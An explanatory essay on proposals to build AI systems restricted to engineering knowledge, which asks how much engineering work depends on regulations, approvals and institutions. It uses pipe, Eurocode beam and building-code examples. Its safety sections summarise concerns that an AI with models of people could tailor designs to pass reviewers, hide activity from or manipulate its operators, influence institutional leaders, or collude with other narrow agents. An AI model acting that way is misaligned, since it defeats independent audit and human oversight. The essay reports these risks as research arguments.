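# How far engineering and planning work depends on particular regulations, budgets and organisations

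## What a restricted AI system leaves out, and why

A domain-restricted system is an AI system that its developers train on and use for a limited subject, such as engineering, while deliberately leaving out knowledge of people and institutions. Existing narrow AI programs can already outperform people at predicting protein structures, playing chess or finding cancers in medical images. They contain no information about how a city council works because their developers had no reason to include it. The safety proposal is to leave out such information deliberately in far more capable systems, on the theory that a powerful engineering system with no information about human beings is poorly equipped to deceive or manipulate them.

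The restriction gives up some of the benefits of broad training. Developers train the leading general-purpose models on material about nearly everything. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) explains that learning systems gain a great deal from variety because they can apply a pattern of reasoning from one field to another, but that the same breadth can enable dangerous plans.

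In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), the safety researcher Evan Hubinger described a version of this idea called STEM AI. Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems from science, engineering and mathematics. They would use transparency tools, which are methods for inspecting a network's internal computation, to check that the model represents nothing outside that material. Hubinger thought the most capable systems of this kind would likely still acquire goals at odds with human interests in the limit. He hoped other safety techniques would work more easily on a system with no model of human beings, partly because modelling an agent may itself push a system towards behaving like one. He also noted that a model whose own computation stays within the permitted material could still build a second model whose computation does not. He considered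 the range of possible uses one of the proposal's biggest difficulties.

Before the idea had its current name, Drexler (2015) worked out in *MDL Intelligence Distillation* how developers might build such a system. (MDL stands for minimum description length, roughly the size of the most compact version of a thing.) They would strip a learner of as much stored information as possible while keeping its ability to learn. Then they would teach it one speciality and control all the information it received, a practice Drexler called knowledge metering. One of his examples is a system that solves the joint structural, mechanical, thermal and aerodynamic problems of hypersonic aircraft design without any knowledge of language, politics or geophysics. It would receive its tasks through a fixed interface, as mathematical expressions or physical specifications. *Behaviorist genie*, an entry in Arbital,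 an online reference work on AI alignment, describes a closely related AI that is very good with material objects and technology, but that its designers have kept from modelling minds in more than an approved level of detail.

### The case against human models

*Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), by Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant, gives the fullest argument for leaving human models out of an AI system. Kumar was then at DeepMind and Garrabrant at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit. They use "human model" to mean a model of what people want or approve of, or one that imitates some other part of human thinking or behaviour.

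Suppose, they write, that a city wants an AI system to design its mass transit network. The engineers test the system on invented city data, then on stranger invented data, and each time they get a sensible-looking design with metrics and arguments in its favour. Whether they should then use the system for the real city depends on why the designs look sensible. If the system has no model of human approval, a design that looks good probably does so because it is good. If it has such a model, some of the optimisation may have gone into making the design look good to people.

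Suppose, for illustration, that half of a system's designs are sound, and that reviewers pass every sound design and one in twenty of the unsound ones. A design that passes is then sound with probability 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.025), or about 95 per cent. But suppose the system predicts the reviewers so well that they pass every unsound design it submits. Every design now passes, so the probability that a passing design is sound drops back to 50 per cent, even though the reviewers have worked just as hard. Kumar and Garrabrant describe this as a loss of independent audit, and compare it to a student who prepares from past exam papers instead of learning the material.

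Leaving out human models does not completely remove the pressure towards designs whose flaws people miss. Engineers who repeatedly reject a flawed design and rebuild the system will tend to end up with versions whose flaws they fail to notice. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this pressure weaker because it acts only between versions, while a system with a human model applies it throughout its own search.

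Their other main worry is manipulation. A system with a good psychological model of its operators can much more easily hide an activity from them or talk them out of an objection, and a system that predicts people accurately needs only a small change to start using those predictions to steer them. Detailed knowledge of people also makes ordinary programming mistakes worse. If someone reverses a sign in a system that optimises for solving puzzles, the damage has no particular connection to human welfare, but the same mistake in a system with a detailed representation of what people want could make it pursue what they want least.

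These arguments are from first principles, with no experiments to support them, and Kumar and Garrabrant present them as less than decisive. The audit argument seems the strongest because it requires only ordinary optimisation against human approval, and doesn't assume that the system has goals of its own.

Most of this concerns individual minds, but it extends to institutions. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues observe that in a government or company with a strong hierarchy, an AI system need only influence the leaders, who can then influence everyone under them. Knowing who approves a budget, which office inspects the work and what its inspectors usually skip would show a system where a little influence has the most effect, even if it understood psychology poorly.

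### One pipe, two tasks

Institutional specifics are facts that hold because a particular body made them so: named regulations, budgets, contracts, approval procedures, organisations and their habits. They include a county's application deadline but not the density of water. An abstract formulation states a task in terms of quantities, constraints and an objective, without naming any institution.

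An engineer might meet the same small job in either form. As an abstract formulation it reads: find the smallest diameter that carries this flow at this slope. A standard empirical rule, Manning's formula, gives the flow in a pipe as

Q = (1/n) × A × R^(2/3) × S^(1/2)

where Q is the flow in cubic metres per second, n the roughness of the pipe wall, A the cross-section of the water, R that cross-section divided by the length of wall the water touches, and S the slope. For a round pipe of diameter D running full, A is πD²/4 and R is D/4. Putting those in and solving for the diameter gives

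D = (3.21 × n × Q / √S)^(3/8)

For a flow of 0.5 cubic metres per second, a fall of one metre in a hundred and a roughness of 0.013, typical of concrete, the required pipe diameter is about 0.556 metres. If pipes come in steps of 150 millimetres, the engineer orders the 600-millimetre pipe. An AI system could calculate the diameter and choose the pipe even if its training data never contained the word "county".

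In the other form of the question, the engineer has to size the drainage pipe for this county's permit, and the flow isn't given. The engineer has to find out which storm the county expects the pipe to handle, such as a ten-year or 25-year storm, and which rainfall table and runoff method it accepts for calculating the flow. The county's drainage manual may set a minimum diameter regardless of the hydraulic calculation. It may allow only certain materials, which changes n. It may also cap the flow that leaves the site, in which case the right answer could be a pond with a smaller pipe behind it, rather than just a pipe. The engineer then submits the drawings to the permit office, and the job is finished when the office approves them.

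Suppose the county's choice of storm raises the flow by 30 per cent. The formula now gives 0.613 metres, so the 600-millimetre pipe is too small. The physics is the same, and the county's decision changes only one number in the calculation, from 0.5 to 0.65. Someone could give a restricted system that number without saying where it came from. Other parts of the job are harder to hand over, including the approval itself, which no calculation can supply.

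The usefulness of a domain-restricted system depends on which of the two forms real work takes. If most engineering and planning resembles the county version, such a system can do little of it alone, because somebody else must first read the manual and write out the abstract problem. In Kumar and Garrabrant's strict statement of this difficulty, people either do the conversion by themselves or get help only from systems that do not model humans. This might be tolerable for a pipe, but if the conversion takes a day and the calculation takes a minute, even a perfect solver saves at most a minute.

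Drexler proposed dividing the work among specialists. An interface specialist would discuss the task with human users in a restricted subset of ordinary language and exchange technical descriptions with the engineering specialists. He treated breaking a task into parts as a separate speciality. This arrangement could work, but it only moves the institutional knowledge to another component. The component that reads the county's manual and talks to the client would then hold the information about people.

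Tasks can also leak information to the system. Kumar and Garrabrant note that even a task that seems independent of people carries some trace of the people who set it, and a transit network carries a lot because it is designed for passengers. Drexler likewise warned that tasks in some domains would bring in significant information about the outside world. For example, if many drainage problems shared the same odd minimum pipe diameter, that would be evidence of a rule. Drexler's remedy is to return the system to a saved earlier state after each job, so that information doesn't accumulate. But this doesn't limit what a single job reveals, and a large one, such as a hospital, could reveal quite a bit.

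### What Scientist AI assumes

The newer proposals for scientific AI without goals mostly don't share this restriction on knowledge. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero in 2025 to develop one such design, which he calls Scientist AI. Its safety case depends on the system having no goals, and its knowledge is left as broad as possible.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues argue in the 2025 paper that dangerous agency needs three ingredients: a range of actions, a drive towards some outcomes over others, and intelligence, which includes knowledge. Removing any one of them should prevent most ways of losing control of an AI. Scientist AI keeps the intelligence but has no drive towards outcomes and few available actions. In these terms, STEM AI reduces the intelligence.

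*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose central component, the Predictor, takes a statement and some context and returns a probability that the statement is true. Before training, a step called contextualisation turns most source texts into records of who claimed what, and when. Direct measurements, executed computations and proofs go in as facts. Training then rewards a good fit to that fixed body of data, and the effects of an answer on the world never feed back into training. The Predictor is still supposed to model other agents' planning and deception. Otherwise it could hardly do its second job, estimating whether releasing a given answer would cause harm.

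The system's model of the world is meant to be very broad. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, in *The Scientist AI*, want it to cover everything "from the motion of particles to human and AI behavior", and they expect much of the necessary knowledge to come from human text. Their sample questions include whether a spacecraft will reach orbit and whether a policy will cut carbon emissions. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* mentions theories of how sociological groups interact. In an earlier blog post, *AI Scientists*, Bengio wrote that the model could include the social norms and laws of a particular society, which are close in kind to the county's drainage manual.

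The system is still a design, and the 2026 paper gives requirements for contextualisation but no completed algorithm. The county's manual would presumably be entered as a record that the county published certain words on a certain date. For most claims, such a record does not establish whether the words are true. But publication by the right body is much of what makes a regulation binding, so for regulations the record might be nearly all the Predictor needs.

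Limits on what users may ask could be a bigger obstacle than gaps in what the system knows. Fornasiere and colleagues are optimistic that a safe public version would need only two constraints: users could ask only factual questions, and they could not ask about the behaviour of agents. Their example of a forbidden question is how an expert chemist would make LSD. Read literally, the second constraint would also forbid asking "Will the permit office accept this drawing?", since that is a question about the behaviour of agents.

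In one part of the plan, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues do restrict what AI systems know. They suggest that a general Scientist AI could generate synthetic data for training narrow systems, each with knowledge of its own scientific domain and no expertise in areas such as persuasion or hacking. They warn that if the narrow systems were agents, several with complementary skills might collude. They argue that narrow systems would be useful because most scientific investigations stay within a single domain. That is plausible for research on protein folding, which works the same way everywhere, but they make no such argument for work that has to meet local permit requirements.

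## When a task can be separated from the institutions around it

Sizing a drainage pipe for a county permit is an optimisation problem with some of its inputs missing. In general form, such a problem reads

minimise f(x) subject to g(x, θ) ≤ 0

Here x is whatever the designer can choose, such as the diameter of the pipe, and f(x) is what the designer wants to minimise, usually cost, weight or time. Each requirement becomes a function g that is zero or negative when the design meets it. For example, "the pipe must carry the flow" becomes "the required flow minus the pipe's capacity must not exceed zero". θ (theta) stands for whatever institutions have fixed, such as the county's choice of storm, its minimum diameter and its list of permitted materials.

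A task can be cleanly separated from its institutions if someone can write down θ and give it to the solver, who then needs nothing else. How close a real task comes to this depends on what θ has to contain.

### What the solver has to receive

A task is easiest to separate from an institution when it depends on the institution only for a value, such as the county's flow of 0.65 cubic metres per second. Somebody has to look the value up and notice when it changes, but the solver needs nothing else from the institution.

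A task that depends on a rule is harder to hand over because the rule can change which constraints apply. Suppose the county demands a pond whenever a site discharges more than a certain flow, and ponds have their own requirements for side slopes and fencing. The constraints then depend on the design, which no single number can express. The solver needs either the rule itself or a program that applies it. Such a program, called a rule evaluator, takes a design proposed by the solver and returns whether the rules allow it and what it costs. Airlines use rule evaluators when they schedule crews. The solver never has to read the rule, although a capable one could probably reconstruct much of it from enough answers. This approach works only for computable clauses, those that somebody can rewrite as rules for a program to check, and the share of a regulation they make up needs to be measured.

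A task depends on judgement when someone has to interpret the institution's wording or purpose for the case at hand. For example, a drainage manual might forbid "unreasonable" erosion downstream. No program can apply that rule until a person decides what is unreasonable for this stream. The decision often simplifies the problem ("keep the water below two metres per second"), but it covers only this case, and a very different design may need a new decision.

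Finally, a task depends on authority when it is complete only once a particular person or body acts, for example by signing or approving a document or awarding a contract. Nothing given to the solver can replace that action.

Most jobs mix these, and all of them begin with constraint finding, or discovering which requirements apply. The formula assumes that θ is complete. If an entry is missing, the solver will still return an answer that looks as good as any other.

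### One beam, several sets of factors

European countries, for example, share standards for the structural design of buildings and bridges, called the Eurocodes, but not all the numbers in them. BSI's *Eurocode — Basis of structural design* (2002), the British edition of the standard that the others build on, leaves certain values and procedures to each country because states kept the right to set values that affect safety. Each country publishes its choices, called Nationally Determined Parameters, in a National Annex.

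Take a steel beam that spans 6 metres and rests on a support at each end. It carries a permanent load of 10 kilonewtons per metre (kN/m), from the floor and its own weight, and a variable load of 5 kN/m, from people and furniture. (A kilonewton is about the weight of 100 kilograms.) The engineer multiplies each load by a partial factor, which allows for loads worse than expected. The effect of the factored loads must not exceed the beam's resistance divided by a factor of its own, as SteelConstruction.info's *AD 388* (2015) explains. For bending, this gives

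g(x, θ) = M(θ) − R(x)/γ ≤ 0

where M is the bending moment from the factored loads, R the bending resistance of the chosen beam and γ the material's factor. For a load w spread evenly over a span L, the largest moment is wL²/8.

The standard's general expression uses factors of 1.35 on the permanent load and 1.5 on the variable load:

w = 1.35 × 10 + 1.5 × 5 = 21.0 kN/m

M = 21.0 × 6² / 8 = 94.5 kNm

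The standard also offers an alternative, in which the engineer evaluates two expressions and uses the worse result. One expression reduces the variable load and the other reduces the permanent load. The UK annex allows either method, according to SteelConstruction.info's *Design codes and standards*, and sets the reductions at 0.7 on the variable load for homes and offices and 0.925 on the permanent load:

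w = 1.35 × 10 + 1.5 × 0.7 × 5 = 18.75 kN/m

w = 0.925 × 1.35 × 10 + 1.5 × 5 = 19.99 kN/m

The second result is larger, so it sets the design moment at 89.9 kNm, about 5 per cent below the general method's result. A country that keeps the standard's recommended value of 0.85 instead of 0.925 gets 85.4 kNm.

The difference can change which beam the engineer orders. Assume steel with a yield strength of 355 newtons per square millimetre, a material factor of 1 and a floor that stops the beam from buckling sideways. The cross-section then needs a plastic modulus, a measure of its bending strength, of 266 cubic centimetres under the general expression, 253 under the UK alternative and 241 with the recommended 0.85. A beam with a modulus of 260 fails the first check and passes the other two. The sizing problem stays the same and only θ changes, so a solver could get all three answers right without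 any information about Britain.

Commercial design software treats these national choices as settings. Bentley's *Ultimate LC*, a help page for one program, lists a permanent-load factor of 1.25 for the UK annex (1.35 × 0.925, rounded) and 1.15 for a generic one (1.35 × 0.85, rounded). SCIA's *Theoretical Background*, the manual for another program, goes through the national choices one by one. That program supports the table of reduction factors for variable loads, but it has no default implementation for the clauses that let an annex give guidance or modify the load combinations.

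Other parts of the same standard are harder to reduce to settings. For foundations, it describes three design approaches and lets each country choose between them in its National Annex. One requires separate calculations with two different tables of factors, another needs only one table, and the third applies different tables to different loads. Foundation design therefore depends on a rule, because the country's choice determines which checks are required.

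Even the beam's reduction factors depend on how someone classifies the room. For storage areas, the UK annex sets the variable-load reduction factor at 1.0, so the load is not reduced. The first of the paired expressions then gives 21.0 kN/m, and the saving disappears. Deciding whether an office's archive room counts as storage may take some judgement.

Under BSI's text, the designer should also agree limits on bending and vibration with the client for each project. The UK annex suggests that the variable load should bend a beam by no more than 1/360 of its span if the beam carries plaster or another brittle finish, and 1/200 for most other beams. For this beam, those limits are 16.7 and 30 millimetres, and meeting the tighter one requires 1.8 times the stiffness. Once the client has decided about the plaster, the designer can treat the limit as a fixed input to the calculation.

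Designers may also depart from the standard's detailed rules if they show that their alternative respects its principles and is at least equivalent in safety, serviceability and durability, but somebody has to judge whether they have shown this. The UK's Building Regulations are looser still. According to SteelConstruction.info, they set only high-level requirements, such as that a structure be safe, and following the Eurocodes is one way to show that these are met. A beam that passes every check can still need someone's approval, and the British edition of the standard warns that compliance does not by itself give immunity from legal obligations.

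### Why no calculation amounts to an approval

The philosopher John Searle's account of institutions explains why the approval stays outside the formula. In *Status functions and institutional facts* (2015), he writes that a knife cuts because of its physical structure, but a twenty-dollar bill buys things only because people collectively accept it as money. He calls the bill's function as money a status function, and the rules that create status functions have the form "X counts as Y in context C". A series of such rules, rather than the chemistry of the ink, can turn marks on a drawing into permission to build: the marks count as a signature, an authorised officer's signature counts as approval, and approval counts as permission.

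People create many of these facts through what Searle, in *Human Social Reality and Language*, calls declarations, utterances that make something so by representing it as so. A chair can adjourn a meeting by saying that it is adjourned, but a visitor who says the same words cannot. Similarly, an officer can grant a permit only because of the officer's status. The permit creates what Searle calls a deontic power, such as a right, a duty or an authorisation.

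A solver's output describes a design. An AI system with enough institutional knowledge might also predict very accurately whether the officer will sign, which could spare applicants many hopeless applications, but its prediction wouldn't give anyone permission to build. The need for official approval therefore puts a domain-restricted system at less of a disadvantage than one might expect, because even a system that knew everything about the county couldn't approve the drawing.

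An institution could delegate an approval decision to software. A county, for example, might resolve that a pass from a particular program counts as approval for small drains. The pass would then count as approval only because of the resolution, which the county could revoke.

Hindriks and Guala dispute Searle's account. In *Institutions, Rules, and Equilibria*, they argue that rules of the form "X counts as Y" can be derived from ordinary rules of conduct, which *A Unified Social Ontology* (2014) expresses as "if X then do Y". On that view, a permit is roughly a label for a pattern of behaviour: builders start work if the officer has signed and wait if not, and it suits each of them to do so as long as the others do. Searle replies that no set of such instructions adds up to a right. For example, "use the land if you occupied it first" doesn't entail that anyone owns the land. The dispute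 changes little for engineering work, because even if Hindriks and Guala are correct, what the builders do depends on whether the officer signed, and a calculation can't substitute for the signature.

### Data that nobody holds in one place

That leaves the numbers, the rules and the answers to questions of judgement. In principle, someone could hand all of these over, but there are well-known arguments that this is hard to do for real problems.

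The economist Friedrich Hayek made one of them about central planning in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He grants that if a planner had all the relevant information, a given set of preferences and complete knowledge of the available means, the remaining problem would be "purely one of logic". In the notation above, someone who has f, g and θ only has to compute. But he objects that no single mind ever has these data for a whole society, since they are scattered among different people in pieces that often contradict each other. Much of this is knowledge of particular circumstances of time and place, such as a machine that stands idle half the day, surplus stock that could cover an interruption in supplies, or a cargo ship about to sail half empty. He argues that statistics can't convey it, because compiling them means lumping together items that differ in location or quality, and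 those differences may be what matters for a decision.

A construction schedule shows the difficulty on a small scale. Suppose the solver's data include four cranes, but the site foreman knows that one stops working in moderate wind and that the best operator leaves on Thursday. This information wasn't written down because nobody asked for it, and it would quickly go out of date. Hayek also argues that economic problems arise only because things change, and that production continues through daily adjustments, with one supplier stepping in when another fails to deliver. For work of this kind, someone would have to keep supplying θ.

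The best reply is an example from the same essay. Suppose a source of tin disappears, or someone finds a new use for tin. The price rises and users of tin use less, without needing to know why it rose. Hayek compares them to an engineer who watches the hands of a few dials. They depend only on a value, though a price usually enters through f, the cost, and not through the constraints. A large amount of social knowledge can apparently reach a solver as a number, without its causes. Hayek was also arguing against the planning of an entire economy. He was willing to imagine a single mind with all the data for some "small, self-contained economic system", and sizing a beam is a smaller problem than that.

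But only things that people trade have prices. The county's fencing rule has no market price, and neither does the county officer's reading of the word "unreasonable". Even the price of tin reflects a shortage only because some people knew about the shortage and acted on it. The foreman's knowledge of the crane doesn't reach the solver unless someone asks. Hayek's argument therefore seems strong for scheduling and purchasing, where the facts change from week to week, and weak for structural sizing, where the rules change slowly. Europe's standards body published the first Eurocodes between 2002 and 2007, and they stay in force until March 2028.

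### Structured in the small

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, raised a different difficulty, which is that people have to make the formula in the first place. Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, lists six features of a well-structured problem. They include a definite test for any proposed solution, with a mechanical way of applying it, and a representation of every state and move that the solver might consider. If the problem involves acting on the world, the representation must also predict the effects of those actions accurately. Almost no problem meets these requirements. Even chess is well structured only for the choice of a single move, because over a whole game the opponent's replies keep changing the problem. Simon concludes that problems in the world start out ill structured and become well structured only as someone prepares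 them for a solver.

Simon's main example is an architect designing a house. The client gives the architect a few needs and a budget, which Simon says the architect will multiply by 1.5 or 2 before accepting it as a constraint. There is not yet a test for a good design, and no list could cover every material the architect might consider. Simon includes ice and camel hides among the possibilities.

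Simon did not mean this as a case against AI. The architect succeeds by breaking the house into parts, such as structure and utilities, and then dividing the utilities into plumbing, heating and wiring. When the architect turns to the heating, they recall its requirements or check a handbook for the indoor temperature to maintain and the coldest weather to expect. At any moment the architect is working on a small, clearly structured problem. Simon describes this as "well structured in the small, but ill structured in the large".

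He found the same pattern in an account of how the British navy designed a battleship in the early twentieth century. The Sea Lords set the speed, range, armament and armour in general terms. Specialists in engines, guns, torpedoes and electrical equipment then worked on their own parts. By the end, some fourteen departments were involved, and the finished design went to the Board for approval. The engine designers could do their part without knowing why the Sea Lords wanted that speed, and a restricted system could be in a similar position.

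Simon also rejected the view that all the real work lies in formulating a problem. He and his colleague Allen Newell pointed out that, if this were so, only the first in a series of tasks from the same environment would be a problem at all. This is encouraging for restricted systems, because one formulation can serve many tasks. If reading the county's manual takes a day and the calculation for a single pipe takes a minute, the reading is nearly all the work for one pipe. For 500 pipes under the same rules, the calculations take more than eight hours, about as long as the reading. Simon did concede that much of the effort goes into structuring problems and only a fraction into solving them.

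Simon's solution is harder to apply when the solver lacks institutional knowledge. His architect relies on a large memory that supplies new constraints, both technical and institutional, as the design develops. Suppose a design gains a basement halfway through, in a district where a flood rule covers basements. An architect who knows the district will probably think of the rule, but a solver without that knowledge won't. Some person or program then has to check for new constraints as long as the design keeps changing, and interrupt when one applies.

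Simon acknowledges that when people break a problem into parts, they neglect the interactions between those parts. For example, a solver might pick a deeper beam because it weighs less, making every floor of a thirty-storey building 100 millimetres thicker and the whole building three metres taller. If the city limits the building's height, the owner loses a storey to save some steel, even though the solver's answer was correct for the problem it was given. The navy's departments settled such conflicts at round-table conferences, where participants could compare what each requirement was worth to the ship.

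### Problems with no definitive formulation

In the same year, Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, Berkeley professors of design and city planning, argued in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973) that for some problems the preparation can never be complete. They called these problems "wicked", in the sense of tricky or malignant, and ordinary ones "tame". Someone can write down everything needed to solve a tame problem before the solving starts, but the information needed for a wicked one depends on the solution people have in mind. Each way of describing a wicked problem already favours a particular remedy. If poverty is described as a problem of low income, for example, the cause may be a weak economy or a lack of skills. If it is a lack of skills, the problem now includes the schools, and one has to ask what is wrong with them.

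They apply this directly to optimisation. A model needs a set of possible solutions, constraints and a measure of performance, and they write that supplying these "is the wicked part of the problem". They think the later search for the best solution is very likely less essential. In the notation used here, people disagree about f, g and θ themselves. Planners also can't test their formulation by trial and error, since they can't build a freeway to see how it works and then easily undo it. Planners stop because they run out of time, money or patience, not because the problem is finished.

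Rittel and Webber themselves exempt much of engineering from this argument. They say that the problems scientists and engineers have usually worked on are mostly tame, and they list mechanical engineering design among the fields where people can try things without penalty. Their examples of wicked problems are matters of public policy, such as where to put a freeway, how to adjust a tax rate or what to do about crime. Once the authorities have chosen a freeway's route, an engineer can completely specify the beams for its bridges.

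Institutions also do much to make engineering problems well defined. How safe a floor should be, given that safer floors cost more, is a question about values with no correct answer. Committees and governments have already debated it, and everyone who designs to the code uses the result, the factor of 1.35. So the institutions that make engineering work depend on local facts are also part of the reason it can be computed at all.

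Policy analysts have methods for problems that no institution has settled. Dunn's *Problem Structuring in Public Policy Analysis* describes systematic procedures for structuring ill-defined and wicked problems. A fast solver could help structure such a problem without understanding the dispute. Planners could run twenty versions of a freeway problem, each with different weights on cost, noise and demolished homes, and look at the routes before arguing further. This fits Rittel and Webber's recommendation to treat planning as a process of argument in which the problem and its solution take shape together. People would still have to choose the weights and decide what to do with the results.

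Rittel and Webber also thought it morally objectionable to treat a wicked problem as a tame one, or to tame it too early. A system that receives only f, g and θ cannot detect when someone has done this. Kumar and Garrabrant used a mass transit network to illustrate the case for leaving out human models. Planning such a network includes deciding which neighbourhoods should get a station and how to weigh a shorter journey for one group against a longer one for another, and a city may never finish arguing about these questions. A restricted system could design the station roofs, but it could plan the network only after someone had settled those questions, at least provisionally.

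## Regulatory compliance: how much of the text becomes explicit rules

People have already settled many such questions in building regulation, at least provisionally, and written down the answers, some of which are easy to turn into constraints. Under the official guidance on fire safety in English houses, every storey should have at least one smoke alarm, and a solver could meet that requirement without knowing who made it. Under the same guidance, escape routes should be "of sufficient number and capacity", so somebody has to decide what is sufficient. How much regulated design work a domain-restricted system could do depends partly on how much of the text is as explicit as the smoke-alarm clause.

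Many architects now design with building information models, three-dimensional models in which every door, wall and room is an object with recorded properties, such as its width. Software can check such a model against a rule, but someone first has to write the rule as a program. Several research teams have therefore gone through regulations and similar documents to see how many of the clauses can be written as programs.

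### Five counts

The lowest figure comes from requests for proposals, the briefs in which clients tell designers what they want, rather than from regulations. In *Requirements for computational rule checking of requests for proposals (RFPs)*, Uhm and colleagues (2015) analysed 27 South Korean briefs for hospitals, courthouses and other large public buildings. They judged that a computer could interpret 1,331 of the 9,833 sentences, or 14 per cent. They also took another 7,040 rules from tables in the briefs. Counting each of those rules as a sentence would raise the share to about half.

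Malsane, Matthews and Lockley (2013), in *An object model development for the UK automated compliance checking*, sorted the 137 clauses of the fire safety guidance for houses in England and Wales. They found that a program could check 27 of them (19.7 per cent) directly and that another 64 needed interpretation first. They considered the remaining 46 unsuitable for automatic checking. The boundary isn't sharp. One of the 27 clauses is about placing smoke alarms between bedrooms and the places "where fires are most likely to start", but they also quote it to show why conversion needs experts.

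Later teams automated part of the sorting. In *A Clustering Approach for Analyzing the Computability of Building Code Requirements*, Zhang and El-Gohary (2018) used an algorithm to group sentences from the International Building Code, a model code that many American jurisdictions adopt, and then assessed how computable each type of sentence was. In a later paper, *Clustering-based Approach for Building Code Computability Analysis*, they rated 32.6 per cent of the code's clauses as having high or moderately high computability, according to a survey of earlier counts by Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) in *A Text Classification-Based Approach for Evaluating and Enhancing the Machine Interpretability*. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues also trained a language model to classify clauses and ran it on more than 150 Chinese building codes. They found that machines could interpret an average of 34.40 per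 cent of a code.

The highest of the five figures is 47 per cent. In *Automated compliance checking in healthcare building design*, Soliman-Junior, Tzortzopoulos and colleagues (2021) identified more than 3,800 separate requirements in five British documents on healthcare building design. They could restate 1,801 of these as logical rules, and 94 per cent of those rules needed only one or a few explicit pieces of data, such as the recommended floor area of a utility room. Most of the other requirements could not be restated this way because their wording was subjective.

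Ranking or averaging these figures would be a mistake because the studies counted different units. Uhm and colleagues counted sentences, Malsane and colleagues counted clauses, and Soliman-Junior and colleagues counted individual requirements, so a page of room dimensions can count once in one study and thirty times in another. In one British document on clinical rooms, 641 passages and diagrams yielded 1,872 requirements.

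The researchers also disagreed about what makes a clause computable. Malsane and colleagues accepted only clauses with an obvious check. Adding the 64 that needed interpretation would have raised their share of computable clauses to 66 per cent. Zheng and colleagues asked whether a building model could supply the data for a clause, and set aside clauses about construction and maintenance. Soliman-Junior and colleagues required only that a sentence have the right logical form, even if no existing software could check it.

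Soliman-Junior and colleagues tested the rules from one document about primary care buildings in Solibri Model Checker, a commercial program. They could express 54 per cent of the document's 782 requirements as logical rules but could check only 28 per cent in Solibri, because its built-in rule templates did not fit the rest. When they checked corridor widths, the program flagged the doors as inaccessible, possibly because it treated them as obstacles. The 28 per cent figure therefore partly reflects the limits of the software in 2021, and better programs would raise it without any change to the regulations.

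These counts also do not weight clauses by importance, although a design normally has to satisfy all the binding ones. Leaving some out is a particular problem for optimisation. The British guidance, for example, asks for "adequate space" around heating and ventilation plant so that people can inspect and replace it. A solver given only the computable requirements and set to minimise floor area will shrink the plant room as far as those requirements allow, even if a technician can no longer get in. If half the requirements are missing, a fast optimiser may well produce a worse design than an ordinary architect who has never run an optimisation.

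### Turning vague wording into numbers

Some clauses are vague only because of their wording. Better drafting could remove this vagueness, which Soliman-Junior and colleagues call artificial subjectivity. For example, one document requires "adequate sound insulation" between rooms, although a separate technical memorandum already defines acceptable sound levels. They contrast this with natural subjectivity, where nobody can measure the quality directly, as in the requirement for a "safe and secure" children's play area.

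In *Experiences on Converting Interpretative Regulations into Computable Rules*, Hjelseth (2012) proposed classifying the statements in a regulation by what a person has to do with them. A person can transcribe some statements directly into computable rules. Others might be transformed by finding a measurable quantity that stands in for a qualitative goal. The rest have to be transferred to a professional, who interprets them for each building. Hjelseth applied this classification to ISO 21542, an international standard on access for disabled people, and obtained 680 rules. He classified 57 per cent as transcribable, 26 per cent as candidates for transformation and 17 per cent as matters for a professional. Of the mandatory statements (those with "shall"), 66 per cent were transcribable, compared with 44 per cent of the recommendations.

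If every transformation succeeded, 83 per cent of the standard would be computable, but Hjelseth's examples show how much remains to be decided. He turns "slip-resistant" into a coefficient of friction, and "as close as possible" (for parking spaces near an entrance) into a maximum distance. His table leaves the numbers blank, giving the distance as "x mm". For windows that should be "easy to open and close", he suggests a list of types that some organisation has approved, so the vague requirement would be replaced by one that depends on that organisation.

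Even deciding whether a requirement sets a maximum or a minimum takes care. The standard requires a powered door to stay open for "sufficient time" for safe passage. Hjelseth lists this as a maximum number of seconds, although the natural reading seems to be a minimum. A solver given the constraint as written in the table could satisfy it with a door that closes on people.

Hjelseth argues that building professionals often agree on what a qualitative statement means in practice, which seems right for friction on a bathroom floor. Where they agree, someone can make the judgement once and give the solver a value. But if an engineer interprets "as close as possible" as 30 metres, the official who reviews the drawings doesn't have to accept that figure unless the regulator adopts it.

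### Encoding New Zealand's building code

Sorting clauses shows only what someone could encode in principle, but a team in New Zealand did the encoding. Dimyadi, Fernando and colleagues (2020) worked on 20 Acceptable Solutions and two Verification Methods in *Computerising the New Zealand Building Code for Automated Compliance Audit*. New Zealand's code states how a building must perform, and these documents give detailed ways of achieving that. A local authority has to accept a design that follows them. The team therefore started with the most explicit part of the system.

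Six experts, in fields from fire engineering to computational logic, broke each sentence into conditions and a conclusion. A colleague reviewed the result, and software then checked it and converted it into a standard format for legal rules. In six months they produced 10,729 rules, covering about 80 per cent of the text that imposes requirements. If all six worked full time, each produced roughly 14 rules per working day.

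The 80 per cent is much higher than any of the five earlier figures, but software could not apply all of that text unaided. When Dimyadi and colleagues tested some of the rules on a building model, only about half worked without further human input. Together, the two figures suggest that about 40 per cent of the text was ready for automatic use. This estimate is rough because the tests were preliminary and used a single model.

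The failures happened mainly because the building model lacked detail. This is fairly good news for a restricted system, because a designer can add ordinary technical information about a wall or a drain without explaining anything about New Zealand.

The wording caused a different problem, because even these prescriptive documents contain phrases such as "where practicable". Suppose a clause requires a level threshold at the front door where practicable. A program can check whether the threshold is level, but if it isn't, someone has to decide whether a level one was practicable given the site's slope, drainage and the cost. Dimyadi and colleagues accept this limit and expect people or other tools to step in where needed.

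The team also found contradictions that ordinary readers had presumably been working around. In some cases, following the Acceptable Solution for one part of the code meant violating the Acceptable Solution for another. A solver given both as strict constraints would find no valid design.

### Somebody has to read the regulation first

A computable clause can be passed to a solver as a constraint. If nₛ is the number of smoke alarms on storey s, the English clause becomes

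nₛ ≥ 1 for every storey s

and the solver needs no other information about it. But somebody had to read the guidance to find that clause, and had to read the other 136 to know what else applied. They also had to decide whether "smoke alarm", "smoke detector" and "detection equipment" meant the same thing, because, as Malsane and colleagues complain, the document uses such terms inconsistently.

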